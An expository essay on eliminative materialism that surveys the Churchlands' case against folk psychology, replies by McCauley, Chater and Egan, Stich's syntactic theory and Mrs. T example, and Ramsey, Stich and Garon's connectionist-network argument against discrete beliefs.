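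Horgan and Woodward add that psychologists who posit belief-like and desire-like states have made surprising predictions that experiments confirmed. It would be odd to reject these theories because folk psychology has not improved, just as it would be odd to reject a physical theory of forces because ordinary ideas of pushing and pulling have stayed the same. Patricia Kitcher also defended scientific psychology of this kind in her 1984 paper "In Defense of Intentional Psychology". But the Churchlands would not simply accept its results as support for folk psychology. Robert McCauley (1986), in *Intertheoretic Relations and the Future of Psychology*, notes that Paul Churchland also directs his arguments against theories in cognitive psychology. Churchland could ask whether the psychologists succeed because of the belief-like states in their theories or in spite of them.

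Horgan and Woodward also question whether progress is the right test. Someone who uses folk psychology usually wants to know why a particular person did a particular thing, as a detective or a historian does. She applies generalizations and isn't expected to discover new ones. For a thousand years people have correctly judged that a rock broke a pot, that a camel died for lack of water, and that heat makes water boil, though these judgments haven't advanced in that time.

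According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Churchlands also argue that it would be surprising if people had got the mind right first time, since folk physics, folk biology and folk ideas about disease all proved badly wrong and the mind is a harder subject than any of these. The boiling water example bears on this argument because it shows that a bad theory can leave many everyday causal judgments intact. Scientists who believed in caloric were wrong about what heat is, but they were right that the fire boiled the kettle. The example doesn't settle whether belief is like heat, which survived the change of theory, or like caloric, which didn't.

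### Isolation from the other sciences

Churchland thinks folk psychology does worst on his third count. Physicists, chemists, evolutionary biologists and neuroscientists can together give an account of what human beings are made of, how they develop, and how they sense and move. The account has many gaps, but its parts support one another. Folk psychology has no place in it. Churchland writes that folk psychology's categories "stand magnificently alone", and he compares folk psychology to alchemy when modern chemistry was taking shape.

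He thinks a reduction is missing. In a 1979 book that Horgan and Woodward quote, he describes the ideal case. Scientists find rules that pair the terms of the old theory with expressions in the new one that can replace them wherever they are used. Under these pairings, the central principles of the old theory must correspond to general statements that follow from the new one. For folk psychology, this would mean finding a neural description that applies whenever we would say that someone believes it will rain, and others for states such as wanting to stay dry. A counterpart of the folk law that connects beliefs and desires with action would then have to follow from the laws of neuroscience.

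McCauley explains that Churchland treats reduction as a matter of degree. On his account, a true theory can reduce a false one if it preserves a good enough image of the old theory's main claims, as relativity theory does for classical mechanics. Folk psychology could therefore be strictly false and still survive in the same way, provided its errors were not too large.

Horgan and Woodward agree that an ideal reduction is unlikely. Nobody designed folk psychology to fit modern science, and if it is true of people, it could also be true of Martians with a different chemistry. But they deny that it must reduce to neuroscience to be true. They point to Donald Davidson's anomalous monism, which holds that each mental event is an event in the brain, although no strict laws connect kinds of mental event with kinds of brain event. Similarly, one payment of ten pounds is the handing over of a note,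 and another is a change in a bank's computer. Each is a physical event. No description in physics fits all payments and nothing else, but that doesn't show that people never make payments.

Horgan and Woodward call Churchland's argument fallacious because he moves from "probably not reducible" to "probably false" without considering Davidson's alternative. They are right that the second doesn't follow from the first. But Churchland is also weighing evidence, and a theory that connected smoothly with neuroscience would have support that folk psychology lacks. Without that support, the case for folk psychology depends on its own record, so the dispute over its successes and failures matters a great deal.

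Churchland officially concludes only that folk psychology is a serious candidate for elimination, but later in the same paper he calls it "quite probably" a false theory. His evidence better supports the more cautious claim. Most of the items on his list are things folk psychology leaves unexplained rather than things it gets wrong, his account of its history is open to dispute, and beliefs could exist even if folk psychology can't be reduced to neuroscience.

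### The alchemists' defence

Functionalists did not worry about the demand for reduction because they took folk psychology to describe an abstract organization rather than neurons. Churchland responds with a story about alchemy.

Alchemists explained the properties of materials by the presence of spirits. In one version there were four, called mercury, sulphur, yellow arsenic and sal ammoniac. The spirit of mercury made metals shiny and allowed them to melt, while sulphur accounted for other features of metals and their ores. Alchemists had some practical control over materials, but Churchland thinks they owed it mostly to the lore that apprentices learned from their masters, and that the theory made their practice seem intelligible but did little to guide it.

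Chemists such as Lavoisier and Dalton eventually classified substances differently. The alchemists' categories cut across the new ones, so nobody could reduce the old theory to the new, and chemists dropped the spirits. Churchland then imagines that alchemy had survived a little longer and found a clever defender, who says that being "ensouled by mercury" is really a functional state. A substance is in that state if it tends to reflect light, melt when heated, unite with other matter in the same state, and so on. The other spirits are also functional states, and each of the four is defined partly by its relations to the rest. The defender argues that the atomic details don't matter, because different materials can have the same overall pattern of dispositions. The defender concludes that alchemy describes its own level of organization, and that chemists can't refute it by failing to find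 spirits among the atoms.

The defender can even say that alchemists know how to make gold, if "gold" means anything with enough of the right dispositions. Churchland says the same trick would save phlogiston and the four humours of medieval medicine.

The story shows that irreducibility is no evidence in a theory's favour. Anyone can redescribe the posits of a failed theory as functional states and claim that the theory belongs to a level of its own. A functionalist defending folk psychology therefore has to show that people have the organization it describes. As Churchland acknowledges, Fodor accepted that the best functional description of people was an empirical matter, though he expected it to resemble folk psychology.

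But the story doesn't show that folk psychology is like alchemy. Readers know that alchemy is a terrible theory because of the history of chemistry, not because its defender uses functional definitions. The definitions may not save alchemy anyway. If "gold" covers everything that looks and melts roughly like gold, the defender is no longer talking about gold. If it requires all of gold's dispositions, including its density and the way it reacts to acids, the alchemists never made any. Folk psychology would fail in the same way only if people lacked the dispositions and inner organization that we attribute to them, which Churchland's other arguments are supposed to make likely.

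In *Contrary Views*, a review of the Churchlands' essay collection *On the Contrary* (1998), Nick Chater (2000) agrees that the comparison of folk psychology with alchemy is exactly right. Both are loose, partly inconsistent collections of beliefs and practices that people developed to control something too complicated for them to understand. But he argues that the same is true of common sense in general. To say what a chair is, we need to know about human bodies, floors, lifting, buying and much else, and none of this forms a tidy theory. If the looseness of folk psychology shows that there are no beliefs, then there seem to be no chairs, tennis or jazz either.

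Paul Churchland replies in the collection that chairs are safe from elimination because people make them to a specification. If an object doesn't fit the specification, the fault lies with the object. He thinks beliefs are different because we use the concept to describe something we didn't make. Chater answers that nobody designed money, words or democracy either, although people created them all. Chater himself accepts that the everyday categories of chairs and beliefs are both incoherent. He adds that the particular objects under his dining table still exist, just as the women drowned as witches existed. Many readers will instead conclude from the example of chairs that a category's looseness is not enough to justify eliminating it.

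Chater also doubts that neuroscience competes with folk psychology, because the two had mostly been explaining different things when he wrote. Cognitive scientists had made progress on topics such as early vision and the structure of memory, where general knowledge of the world plays little part. Folk psychology deals mainly with thinking that draws on such knowledge, and artificial intelligence researchers had found that thinking almost impossible to model. The claim about artificial intelligence is now dated, since language models handle a great deal of everyday knowledge, but his main point does not depend on it.

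### Three imagined futures

People resist eliminativism partly because they can't imagine what would replace talk of belief. Churchland ends his paper with three speculative futures meant to make the idea less strange.

In the first, neuroscientists discover a theory that applies to all brains on earth. It describes a person's cognitive state at any moment as a set of "solids" in an abstract space of four or five dimensions, and its laws specify how these solids move, interact and change. Scientists use it to explain learning, mental illness and differences in intelligence. They also discover that when someone sincerely says a sentence, the language areas of the brain turn a solid into a string of words. Churchland describes this string as a one-dimensional projection of the solid, like a shadow on the wall of Plato's cave.

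A projection loses some information. A ball and a cylinder lit along its length both cast circular shadows, but the shadows will differ as soon as the objects turn. Folk laws about what people will think next would hold without exception only if the sentence that someone's inner state projects to always determined the sentence that their next state projects to. If two people in different inner states assent to the same sentence now but will go on to assent to different ones, no law about the sentences alone could predict the difference.

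Sentences would still carry useful information about people's states, so folk psychology would often work. But Churchland says there would be no law-governed states of the kind it posits. He counts this as elimination even if ordinary people never change how they talk. A defender of belief could reply that the solids behind the sentences are the beliefs, and that people had failed to notice how complicated beliefs are. Nothing in the story rules this out, because Churchland describes how the new theory differs from the old one but not how different it must be before we should say that beliefs don't exist.

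In Churchland's second future, people give up natural language. Scientists discover that the brain can handle a much more powerful system of communication, whose strings are neither true nor false and don't entail one another. Within two generations everyone uses it, and nobody reports attitudes with that-clauses any more. In the third, people connect their brains through artificial links and understand each other as intimately as one half of a brain understands the other, without using sentences. The bundle of fibres joining the two halves of the brain has about 200 million neurons, and if each can be in one of two states each second, it carries at least 200 million bits a second, while speech carries fewer than 500. These futures show how people might stop using the concept of belief, but they don't show that beliefs don't exist, since people can stop talking about something that exists.

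### Do psychology and neuroscience compete?

McCauley accepts that folk psychology may well disappear, but he denies that neuroscience will eliminate it. He finds three claims in Churchland's reasoning. The first is that some pairs of theories are incommensurable, meaning they are so different that few of the important claims of one have counterparts in the other. The second is that scientists must get rid of one theory in any such pair, and the third is that psychology and neuroscience are such a pair. McCauley rejects the last two.

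His objection depends on a distinction between theories that succeed each other and theories that operate at different levels. Eighteenth-century chemists had to choose between phlogiston and oxygen because both belonged to theories of combustion at the same level. Psychologists and neuroscientists work at the same time but at different levels, with psychologists studying what people think and do and neuroscientists studying cells and circuits. When theories at different levels fit together badly, scientists can keep working on both, and results at one level often help those working at the other. Most of Churchland's historical comparisons, including alchemy, involve one theory replacing an earlier one about the same subject.

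McCauley's distinction is helpful, but not every comparison fits it neatly. Churchland also mentions vitalism, which lost ground as organic chemistry advanced. Vital spirit was supposed to explain what living things do, and much of what replaced it was chemistry, a lower-level science. A defender of the distinction could say that better biological theories replaced vitalism and that chemistry merely helped. Even so, the example suggests that lower-level discoveries can do much to discredit a higher-level posit.

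If McCauley is right, the main threat to folk psychology comes from scientific psychology, which has the same subject and could provide a better theory of it. He thinks it reasonable to expect that common-sense psychology will eventually disappear, but he disagrees with Churchland about how this would happen. The disagreement matters for beliefs because a better psychology might keep states much like them. Whether it does is a question for psychologists at least as much as for neuroscientists.

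Ten years later, McCauley argued in *Explanatory Pluralism And The Co-Evolution Of Theories In Science*, part of a collection of essays on the Churchlands' work, that they had not settled on one account of how psychology and neuroscience would develop together. In some passages of *Neurophilosophy*, Patricia Churchland expects the two sciences to "knit themselves into one another". In others, she suggests that neuroscientists will have to demolish psychology and then rebuild it. McCauley prefers a third picture that he also finds in her book, in which both sciences remain partly independent and each benefits from the other.

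The Churchlands replied in the same volume with "McCauley's Demand for a Co-Level Competitor". As the title indicates, they took him to be asking for a rival to folk psychology at its own level. An eliminativist can accept that demand. Paul Churchland had already allowed in 1981 that the correct account of cognition might be abstract and functional, and such a theory could compete with folk psychology directly, even if neuroscience had inspired it.

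The Churchlands thought that outcomes other than elimination were possible. In a joint 1990 paper that McCauley quotes, they wrote that it was reasonable to expect and work toward a reduction of all psychological phenomena to neurobiological and neurocomputational ones. They also said that there were "conflicting indications" about how closely psychology and neuroscience would match. This leaves room for a reduction that keeps much of folk psychology. It also fits their view that reduction comes in degrees, from smooth reduction to outright elimination.

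### Paul Churchland's later view

Writing on his own, Paul Churchland was less tentative. In *A Neurocomputational Perspective* (1989), he replaced the imaginary solids of 1981 with a model from computer simulations of networks of simple units. He now held that the basic states of a thinking creature are patterns of activity across very many units at once. Each pattern is a long list of numbers, or vector, and the connections between units transform one vector into another. Clark quotes a passage from the book about Dennett, who agreed with Churchland that neuroscientists were unlikely to find anything that matches the structure of individual beliefs and desires. From that shared assumption, Churchland was willing to infer that folk psychology is false and that its ontology, meaning the things that exist according to it, is "chimerical".

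This is a firmer conclusion than the one he reached in 1981, but it rests on a prediction about what neuroscientists will find. Clark objects that we have no clear idea of what it would be like to discover that nothing in us corresponds to beliefs. Scientists might find that thinking doesn't use sentences, or that the brain divides up its work in ways nobody expected. Neither discovery would refute folk psychology if, as Clark thinks, we attribute a belief to a person to describe what she as a whole is able and inclined to do. He expects science to add to the folk account of people, not eliminate it.

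Churchland developed the alternative further in *Plato's Camera* (2012). He argued that the brain's basic form of knowledge is a set of maps of the world's lasting features, which the brain builds in high-dimensional spaces as it learns. On his view, judgments we can put into sentences come much later and are more specialized.

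## Stich's 1983 case against content in scientific psychology

The Churchlands expected brain science to contain nothing much like a belief. In *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983), Stich started instead from cognitive psychology, which seemed more compatible with folk psychology. Many cognitive psychologists of the time explained thinking as the manipulation of sentence-like symbols in the brain, and Fodor and others took the success of these explanations to show that beliefs were scientifically respectable. Stich was prepared to accept the symbols but objected to sorting them by content, as we do when we say that two people both believe that it will rain. He thought that doing so was useful in daily life but would hinder a science of behaviour.

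### Mrs. T

Stich first had to work out how people decide what someone believes. Many functionalists held what he calls a narrow causal account, on which two people have the same belief if their inner states have the same causal role. That role includes potential causes and effects, even if they never occur. For example, Otto may believe that all men are mortal without ever having heard of Socrates. He shares this belief with someone who has inferred that Socrates was mortal, as long as he would make the same inference if he learned that Socrates was a man.

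In the chapter *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, Stich tests this account on the case of Mrs. T, a woman who worked for his family when he was a child. The assassination of President McKinley in 1901 had shocked her, and in her sixties she still liked to recount it. In her seventies she began to lose her memory. At first she forgot recent things, such as where she had left her knitting, but eventually she could not remember what a president did or who George Washington was.

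Stich reconstructs from memory a conversation she had some weeks before she died. Asked what had happened to McKinley, she said he was assassinated. She did not know whether he was alive or dead, what an assassination was, or whether assassinated people die. She could not say whether she herself had died, because she no longer remembered what dying was. When asked about McKinley again, she repeated that he was assassinated.

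Almost everyone Stich asked said that Mrs. T did not believe McKinley was assassinated. This is a problem for the narrow causal account if, as Stich supposes, her illness erased memories but left her reasoning intact. He imagines beliefs as sentences on a tiny screen in the head. The illness has wiped nearly everything off Mrs. T's screen but has left "McKinley was assassinated". If someone restored the missing sentences, the surviving one would interact with them as it used to, so its potential causes and effects have not changed. The narrow causal account therefore implies that she still has her old belief. Stich concludes that when we judge whether someone has a particular belief, we also consider what else she believes.

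What a person's words refer to can also affect which beliefs we attribute to them. Stich imagines Tom, a modern American who has heard about Eisenhower, and Dick, a Victorian Englishman who has heard about an invented politician named Reginald Angell-James. Each man heard his politician called "Ike", and they remember the same few facts about him. Both say that Ike played golf a lot. The mental states behind these remarks have the same causal potential, yet most people say that Tom and Dick have different beliefs, especially if it turns out that Angell-James never played golf.

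In other cases people ignore large causal differences. If someone tells Helen Keller and a sighted person that there is a cat in the next room, we would normally say that both come to believe the same thing. But only the sighted person could also have formed this belief by seeing the cat.

### Belief attribution as a judgement of similarity

Stich explains these judgements in the next chapter, *A Content Theory of Belief*. He suggests that when I say "Andrea believes that lead floats on mercury", I am doing a small piece of acting. I say "lead floats on mercury" as though I were asserting it, and I claim that Andrea is in a state similar to the one that would normally lead me to assert it sincerely. I am using a belief that I might have had to describe hers. People compare beliefs mainly in three respects:

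| Kind of similarity | What people compare | Where it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Causal pattern | What would produce each state, and what each would lead to | Keller and the sighted person differ in how they could learn about the cat |
| Ideological | The other beliefs that surround each state | Mrs. T has lost nearly all the beliefs that surround ours about McKinley |
| Reference | What the believers' words refer to | Tom and Dick use "Ike" for different men |

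How much each respect counts depends on the context, as with other judgements of similarity. In 1983, someone discussing climate would have said that the Soviet Union was more like Canada than like Cuba, but someone discussing politics would have said the opposite.

Stich shows the effect of context by adding an experiment to Mrs. T's story. In it, she sees her husband strapped to a chair, apparently receiving painful electric shocks. The experimenter tells her that the red button will stop the shocks if McKinley was assassinated, and the green button will stop them if he was not. She rushes to the red button. It is now very hard not to say that she pressed it because she believed that McKinley was assassinated. Her memory is no better than it was during the conversation, but we are now interested in her inference, which was normal.

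If Stich is right, belief attribution is vague, context-sensitive and relative to the observer. It is vague because there was no moment at which Mrs. T stopped having her belief; her state gradually became less like ours. It is relative to the observer because speakers compare the believer with themselves. Stich mentions a report that the Nuer people of East Africa believe that a cucumber used in certain rituals is an ox. People tend to suspect at first that the Nuer cannot reason properly. As they learn more about Nuer life, the belief seems more sensible, but they also become less sure that any English sentence captures it. Clinicians face a similar problem with a patient who insists that he is both Jesus Christ and a heap of dung.

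Stich thinks that some attributions are precise. A gallery visitor who says that two portraits are very similar is speaking loosely, but an expert who says the same about a Rembrandt and a forgery, after examining both under a microscope, is making a precise claim because the setting supplies a strict standard. Similarly, what someone means by an attribution on a particular occasion can be quite clear, even though the same words would mean something different on another.

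### The syntactic theory of mind

Mrs. T's choice of button shows why Stich thought this way of sorting beliefs was unsuitable for science. A healthy person would have pressed the red button too, and by the same process. Each has a stored sentence about McKinley, hears that the red button will work if that sentence is true, and concludes that it will. A psychologist would want one law to cover both.

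Churchland's folk law of inference, that people who believe *p* and "if *p* then *q*" infer *q*, looks like the right one. But to apply it to Mrs. T, the psychologist must say that she believes McKinley was assassinated. This is false in the context of the conversation but seems true in the context of the experiment. So whether the law covers her depends on the psychologist's interests, even though the process in her head is the same either way.

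Similar problems arise with young children, people with mental illnesses, and members of unfamiliar cultures. Our own sentences may describe their mental states badly or not at all, so laws about content will leave them out even if their minds work by the same principles as ours. Sorting by content can also group very different states together. Looking back on the argument in *Replies to Critics* (2009), Stich says that people sometimes attribute the same content to states in the heads of Einstein, a brain-damaged person and a dog.

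He proposed that psychologists use a syntactic theory of mind instead. Syntax is the form of a sentence, or how it is built from its parts, regardless of what it means. A syntactic version of the law of inference might read: for any inner sentences *A* and *B*, if a person has stored *A* and "if *A* then *B*", she will store *B*, barring interference. A computer program can follow such a rule without information about what the sentences mean. The law applies to Mrs. T like anyone else, because it depends only on the form of her stored sentences and what they cause. Stich had rejected the narrow causal account as a description of what people ordinarily mean by "belief", but he thought something close to it was right for science.

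The syntactic theory may not escape the problems with content. Stich describes narrow causal accounts as grouping states with "the same (or similar)" causal relations. Since no two people reason in exactly the same way, a psychologist who demanded a perfect match would hardly ever find two people with the same inner sentence. But if a rough match is enough, she must again judge how similar two states have to be. She could perhaps set a standard and stick to it, but she could do that for judgements of content too.

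In *What's Wrong with the Syntactic Theory of Mind*, Frances Egan denied that syntactic theories can capture psychological generalizations that content-based theories miss. She argued that content-based theories easily explain many regularities in behaviour that syntactic ones seem unable to explain. For example, one person might hear a fire alarm, another smell smoke and a third read a warning in French, and all three leave the building. They share the belief that the building is on fire, but if that belief takes a different form in each of their heads, there is no simple way to say in purely syntactic terms what they have in common.

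Even if psychologists adopted the syntactic theory, it would not follow that there are no beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the states in a syntactic theory might have much the same causal roles as beliefs, which would make folk psychology partly right. To argue that there are no beliefs, Stich needed evidence that nothing plays the causal role of belief.

### Do speech and action draw on the same beliefs?

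According to folk psychology as Stich describes it, a person has a single stock of beliefs that guides both what she sincerely says and what she does. If she believes the milk is sour, she will say so when asked and won't pour it into her tea. Stich thought some experiments in social psychology gave reason to doubt that the same beliefs guide both.

In a 1970 study, Michael Storms and Richard Nisbett gave people with insomnia a placebo to take shortly before bed. They told some participants that the pill would cause symptoms such as a racing heart and alertness, and others that it would calm them. They expected the first group to blame the pill when they lay awake with their hearts racing, and so to worry less. They expected the second group to conclude that they must be especially upset, since they were agitated even after taking something to relax them. Compared with nights without the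 pill, the participants who expected to be aroused reported falling asleep 28 per cent faster, while those who expected to be calmed reported taking 42 per cent longer.

When the experimenters asked about the change, the participants did not mention the pill. They said, for instance, that an exam had gone well or that a quarrel with a girlfriend was over. Many found the psychologists' explanation interesting but did not think it applied to them.

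Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, discussed this study and many others. In one of their own studies, 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings, which were identical. Twelve per cent chose the pair on the far left, and 40 per cent chose the pair on the far right. No one gave position as a reason, and when the experimenters asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had made a difference. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes, and that they explain their own behaviour using general ideas about what is likely to cause what, much as an outside observer would.

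Stich drew a more radical conclusion from the insomnia study. If the psychologists were right, something in the participants registered that the pill could be making their hearts race, and this affected how they slept but not what they said. He suggested that the brain might have one system that controls speech and another that controls much other behaviour, each with its own store of information. No single state would then guide both speech and other behaviour, as a belief is supposed to in folk psychology, and Stich was inclined to say that in that case there are no beliefs.

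The insomnia study only weakly supports this conclusion. Participants timed their own sleep, so the evidence about their behaviour was also self-reported. Other psychologists had trouble reproducing the effect before Stich's book appeared. Kellogg and Baron reported the opposite pattern in 1975, and another team failed to confirm the original finding a year later. In 1978, Smith and Miller criticized Nisbett and Wilson's wider argument, pointing out that participants in many such experiments see only one condition, so they cannot know that people in another condition behaved differently.

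Even if the results are sound, they mainly show that people can be wrong about why they do things. A shopper who is wrong about why she prefers the stockings on the right may still believe they are the best, say so, and choose them. We could say that the insomniacs had an unconscious belief about the pill and a false belief about why they had slept well. People talk about unconscious and mistaken beliefs all the time. Storms and Nisbett's own explanation also depends on what the participants thought was making their hearts race. Showing that there are no beliefs would require much stronger evidence of separate systems.

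### Egan's reply

In *Deconstructing the Mind* (1996), Stich dropped his claim that content had no place in science and now thought it was an open question whether scientists could build a successful theory using it. By then he had also changed his mind about whether a theory's being false shows that the things it posits don't exist, but he had not explained what was wrong with his earlier arguments against content.

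Egan (2009) accepts Stich's account of how people ordinarily attribute content, including his claim that these attributions are vague and depend on the observer. She also agrees that the laws of a computational theory should not mention content, but she argues that psychologists still need content to connect those laws with the abilities they want to explain.

Suppose a theory of vision describes a mechanism that computes one array of numbers from two others, without mentioning seeing. The theory explains how people see depth only once we interpret the two input arrays as patterns of light on the retinas and the output as the distances of surfaces. Psychologists start with questions about what people perceive or think, such as how they see depth. On Egan's view, content has an important role in science for the same reasons Stich rejected it. Even if its connection with our own interests and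 ways of describing things makes it unsuitable for stating laws, that connection makes it useful for describing what the laws explain.

In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, Egan holds that the inner structures that serve as representations are real but gives a pragmatic account of their content, so she is still not a straightforward defender of content. She develops this view in a 2025 book, *Deflating Mental Representation*. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, call these two commitments "uneasy bedfellows".

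### Stich's answer

Stich replied to Egan in 2009 by drawing on the work of Robert Cummins. In a 1989 book, Cummins argued that it is naive to assume that folk psychology, computational psychology and neuroscience all use the same notion of representation, since each uses it to explain different things. He thought that the meaning computational theories require is connected with the content of ordinary beliefs but is fundamentally very different from it.

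On Egan's account, the content of a state in the visual system depends on which features of the surroundings it tracks. Mrs. T's visual system would have gone on tracking edges and surfaces after she had forgotten what death is, so a vision scientist would give its states the same content before and after her illness. Ordinary content depends partly on a person's other beliefs, so whether we say Mrs. T believes that McKinley was assassinated depends partly on what else she believes. Stich's 1983 arguments were about ordinary content, so he could agree that computational psychologists need some notion of content and still deny that they need the ordinary one.

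But he did not think this settled the matter, because Egan had also argued that other branches of psychology refer to beliefs and desires themselves. Her examples were attribution theory, which studies how people explain behaviour, and research on what infants expect of moving objects. Stich replied that attribution theory had hardly been flourishing, which is a little awkward for his earlier argument, since the insomnia study belonged to that field. He also thought it controversial to say that infants have beliefs about how objects move.

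Stich offered better examples himself. Psychologists who study heuristics and biases have made surprising discoveries about how people form beliefs and preferences. Others, who talk constantly about beliefs and desires, study how children come to understand mental states and why autistic children have difficulty with this. Stich admitted that he had known little of this work in 1983, when much of it did not yet exist, and that he had naively assumed all serious psychology would become computational. It had not, and he saw no reason to think it would. He now accepted that ordinary content does seem to have a role in scientific psychology.

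Computational psychologists had seemed to be using the ordinary notion of content until Cummins looked closely at their theories. Stich thought the same was unlikely to be true of these other branches, but he wasn't certain, because philosophers had hardly studied how their explanations work.

Stich had argued that ordinary content is vague, depends on context and observer, and groups very different states together. These look like serious defects in a scientific category. If psychologists do use this category, as they seem to, their success is puzzling.

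Stich found a possible solution in a paper by Peter Godfrey-Smith that compares talk of representation with the use of models in science. A scientist who uses a model describes a simple imaginary system and treats it as similar to the real one, often without deciding exactly how similar or in which respects. Godfrey-Smith sees this flexibility as an advantage. If physicists and biologists can work productively with loose similarities, perhaps psychologists can too, and the features of content that Stich had criticized may even help them.

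This would undermine Stich's main reason for keeping content out of science. But it would not show that beliefs exist, because a useful model can contain things that don't exist, like the circles in Ptolemy's astronomy.

Stich also questioned his reliance in 1983 on his own intuitions about imaginary cases and those of a few colleagues and students. He and others had since found that philosophers' intuitions often differ from other people's. Perhaps most people would say that Mrs. T still believed that McKinley was assassinated. If so, Stich's account of ordinary content would need revising, and the success of psychologists who use such content might not be puzzling after all.

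## Connectionist networks and separately stored beliefs

The insomnia experiment gave Stich only weak evidence that nothing in people's heads plays the causal role of belief. By the late 1980s he thought a new kind of computer model, the connectionist network, might provide stronger evidence. These networks consist of simple units joined by connections of different strengths, and they store information in those strengths. In *From connectionism to eliminativism*, a short commentary on the work of the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, Stich suggested that very radical conclusions about folk psychology would follow if such models could explain a broad range of psychological phenomena. Ramsey, Stich and Garon developed this suggestion into a detailed argument in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), and built a small network to illustrate it.

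### Acting on one reason and not another

The argument starts from Ramsey and colleagues' claim that folk psychology attributes three features to beliefs and other propositional attitudes. Beliefs are semantically interpretable, meaning that they have content and that people who share a belief tend to think and act alike in certain ways because of that content. They are functionally discrete, so a person can gain or lose one while keeping the rest. They are also causally active, meaning that they help produce other attitudes and behaviour. Stich had named this combination "propositional modularity" in 1983.

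Ramsey and colleagues illustrate discreteness with the example of Henry, who wakes from a nap having forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, but nothing else. Nobody finds this story incoherent. Henry couldn't have acquired the belief without knowing something about cars, keys and refrigerators, but once he has that background, he can gain or lose the belief by itself.

A person can also have two reasons for doing something and act on only one of them. Alice wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and she believes she can do either at her office. She may go there only because she wants to see the assistant. In that case, her desire to send e-mail would have taken her to the office if she had not wanted to see him, but it did not cause this trip.

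The same can happen with beliefs. A butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train no longer runs, and he concludes that the butler is lying. He may have used his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. According to folk psychology, there is usually a fact about which of these happened, even if nobody can find out.

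Egan, whose reply to this argument comes up below, notes as a small correction that someone who forgets that he unplugged the phone also forgets that he unplugged something, so beliefs probably come and go in clusters. Corbi (1993), in *Classical and Connectionist Models*, goes further, arguing that beliefs are discrete only to a degree because each depends to some extent on others. Both points seem right, but neither removes the difficulty that the Clouseau example raises. However closely his beliefs about the hotel and the train are connected, we still expect the question of which belief he used to have an answer.

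### The language of thought

Fodor's language of thought hypothesis, if true, would explain how beliefs could have all three features. It holds that to believe something is to have a sentence with that content stored in a certain way in the brain's inner code. Philosophers often say that the sentence is in a "belief box". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* explains that this is a metaphor for whatever role in processing makes a stored sentence count as a belief. A sentence in the "desire box" has a different role. Clouseau would have one sentence about the hotel in his belief box and another about the train. His brain could use either one in an inference without the other, and could lose either one and keep the other.

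The hypothesis would vindicate folk psychology, because it posits inner states that match beliefs and desires in attitude and content. It also explains how content could matter even if, as in Stich's syntactic theory, the brain responds only to the form of its sentences. If the form of those sentences reflects their meaning, the brain's processing will fit their meaning too.

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, Fodor's main argument for the hypothesis resembles one that Chomsky had used about language. People can think indefinitely many new thoughts, and someone who can think one thought can also think related ones. For example, anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. We would expect both facts if thoughts consist of parts that the mind can recombine. Corbi points out that the argument is an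 inference to the best explanation, so it loses force if connectionists can explain the same facts without inner sentences.

Beliefs could be discrete even if there is no language of thought. Psychologists such as Allan Collins and Ross Quillian developed "semantic networks" in which each remembered proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts involved. A modeller can delete the node for "cats have paws" without changing the rest of the memory. Ramsey and colleagues say that nearly all psychological models of memory before connectionism, apart from those of behaviourists, were compatible with propositional modularity.

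### Network A and Network B

Some connectionist networks are compatible with it too. If one unit represents dogs, another represents fur, and a strong connection joins them, that connection can count as the network's representation that dogs have fur. Ramsey and colleagues' argument concerns networks that meet three conditions. They spread the information about each proposition over many connections, their inner units don't individually stand for anything we could name, and their builders intend them as models of thinking itself. The last condition matters because some people regard connectionist networks only as models of the hardware on which a symbol-using mind runs. On that view, the networks would no more conflict with folk psychology than the circuits in Pylyshyn's example conflict with the computer's program.

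The authors' first example, Network A, has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. The input units receive a string of 16 ones and zeros that encodes a sentence, with eight digits for the subject and eight for what the sentence attributes to it. These are some of the sentences:

| Sentence | Subject | Rest of the sentence | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | True |
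| Cats have fur | 11001100 | 00001111 | True |
| Fish have scales | 11110000 | 00110000 | True |
| Cats have gills | 11001100 | 00000011 | False |
| Fish have eggs (Network B only) | 11110000 | 11001000 | True |

Each hidden unit computes a value from all the inputs. In networks of this type the calculation is typically

*h* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₆*x*₁₆ + *b*),

where the *x*s are the input digits, the *w*s are the strengths, or weights, of the connections to that unit, *b* is a number called the unit's bias, and *f* squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. The output unit does the same with the four hidden values. An output near 1 means "true" and an output near 0 means "false". If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, as is usual, the network has 68 weights and five biases.

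Ramsey and colleagues trained Network A on 16 sentences, ten true and six false. They used back-propagation, a procedure that compares the output with the correct answer and adjusts the weights and biases to reduce the error. They stopped when the network's output was consistently above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also judged some sentences outside the training set correctly, responding positively to "Cats have legs" and negatively to "Cats have scales".

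They then trained Network B in the same way on the same 16 sentences plus "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, adding a proposition would mean adding a node and some links. The differences between Network A and Network B, however, were many and widespread, and none could be singled out as the representation that fish have eggs.

### From the networks to the conclusion

The argument from these networks to eliminativism has five steps:

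1. According to folk psychology, beliefs are discrete states with content, and there is generally a fact about whether a particular belief played a role in a particular inference or action.
2. Whenever Network A responds to a sentence, many of its weights, biases and hidden units contribute to the output, and each of them also helps to store information about many other sentences.
3. So no part or state of the network represents that dogs have fur and can be active while the representations of the other propositions are inactive.
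4. So nothing in the network is the belief that dogs have fur.
5. If the best models of human memory are like Network A, nothing in people is such a belief either, and beliefs do not exist.

Ramsey and colleagues also make the point in terms of scientific laws. Folk psychology treats people who believe that dogs have fur as a psychological kind that we can generalize about. Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, and so would any number of others trained on slightly different sets of sentences. But these networks share no feature that connectionists could describe in their own terms and use in a law. To a connectionist, they form only a "chaotically disjunctive set". Fodor, who defends folk psychology, suggested this version of the argument.

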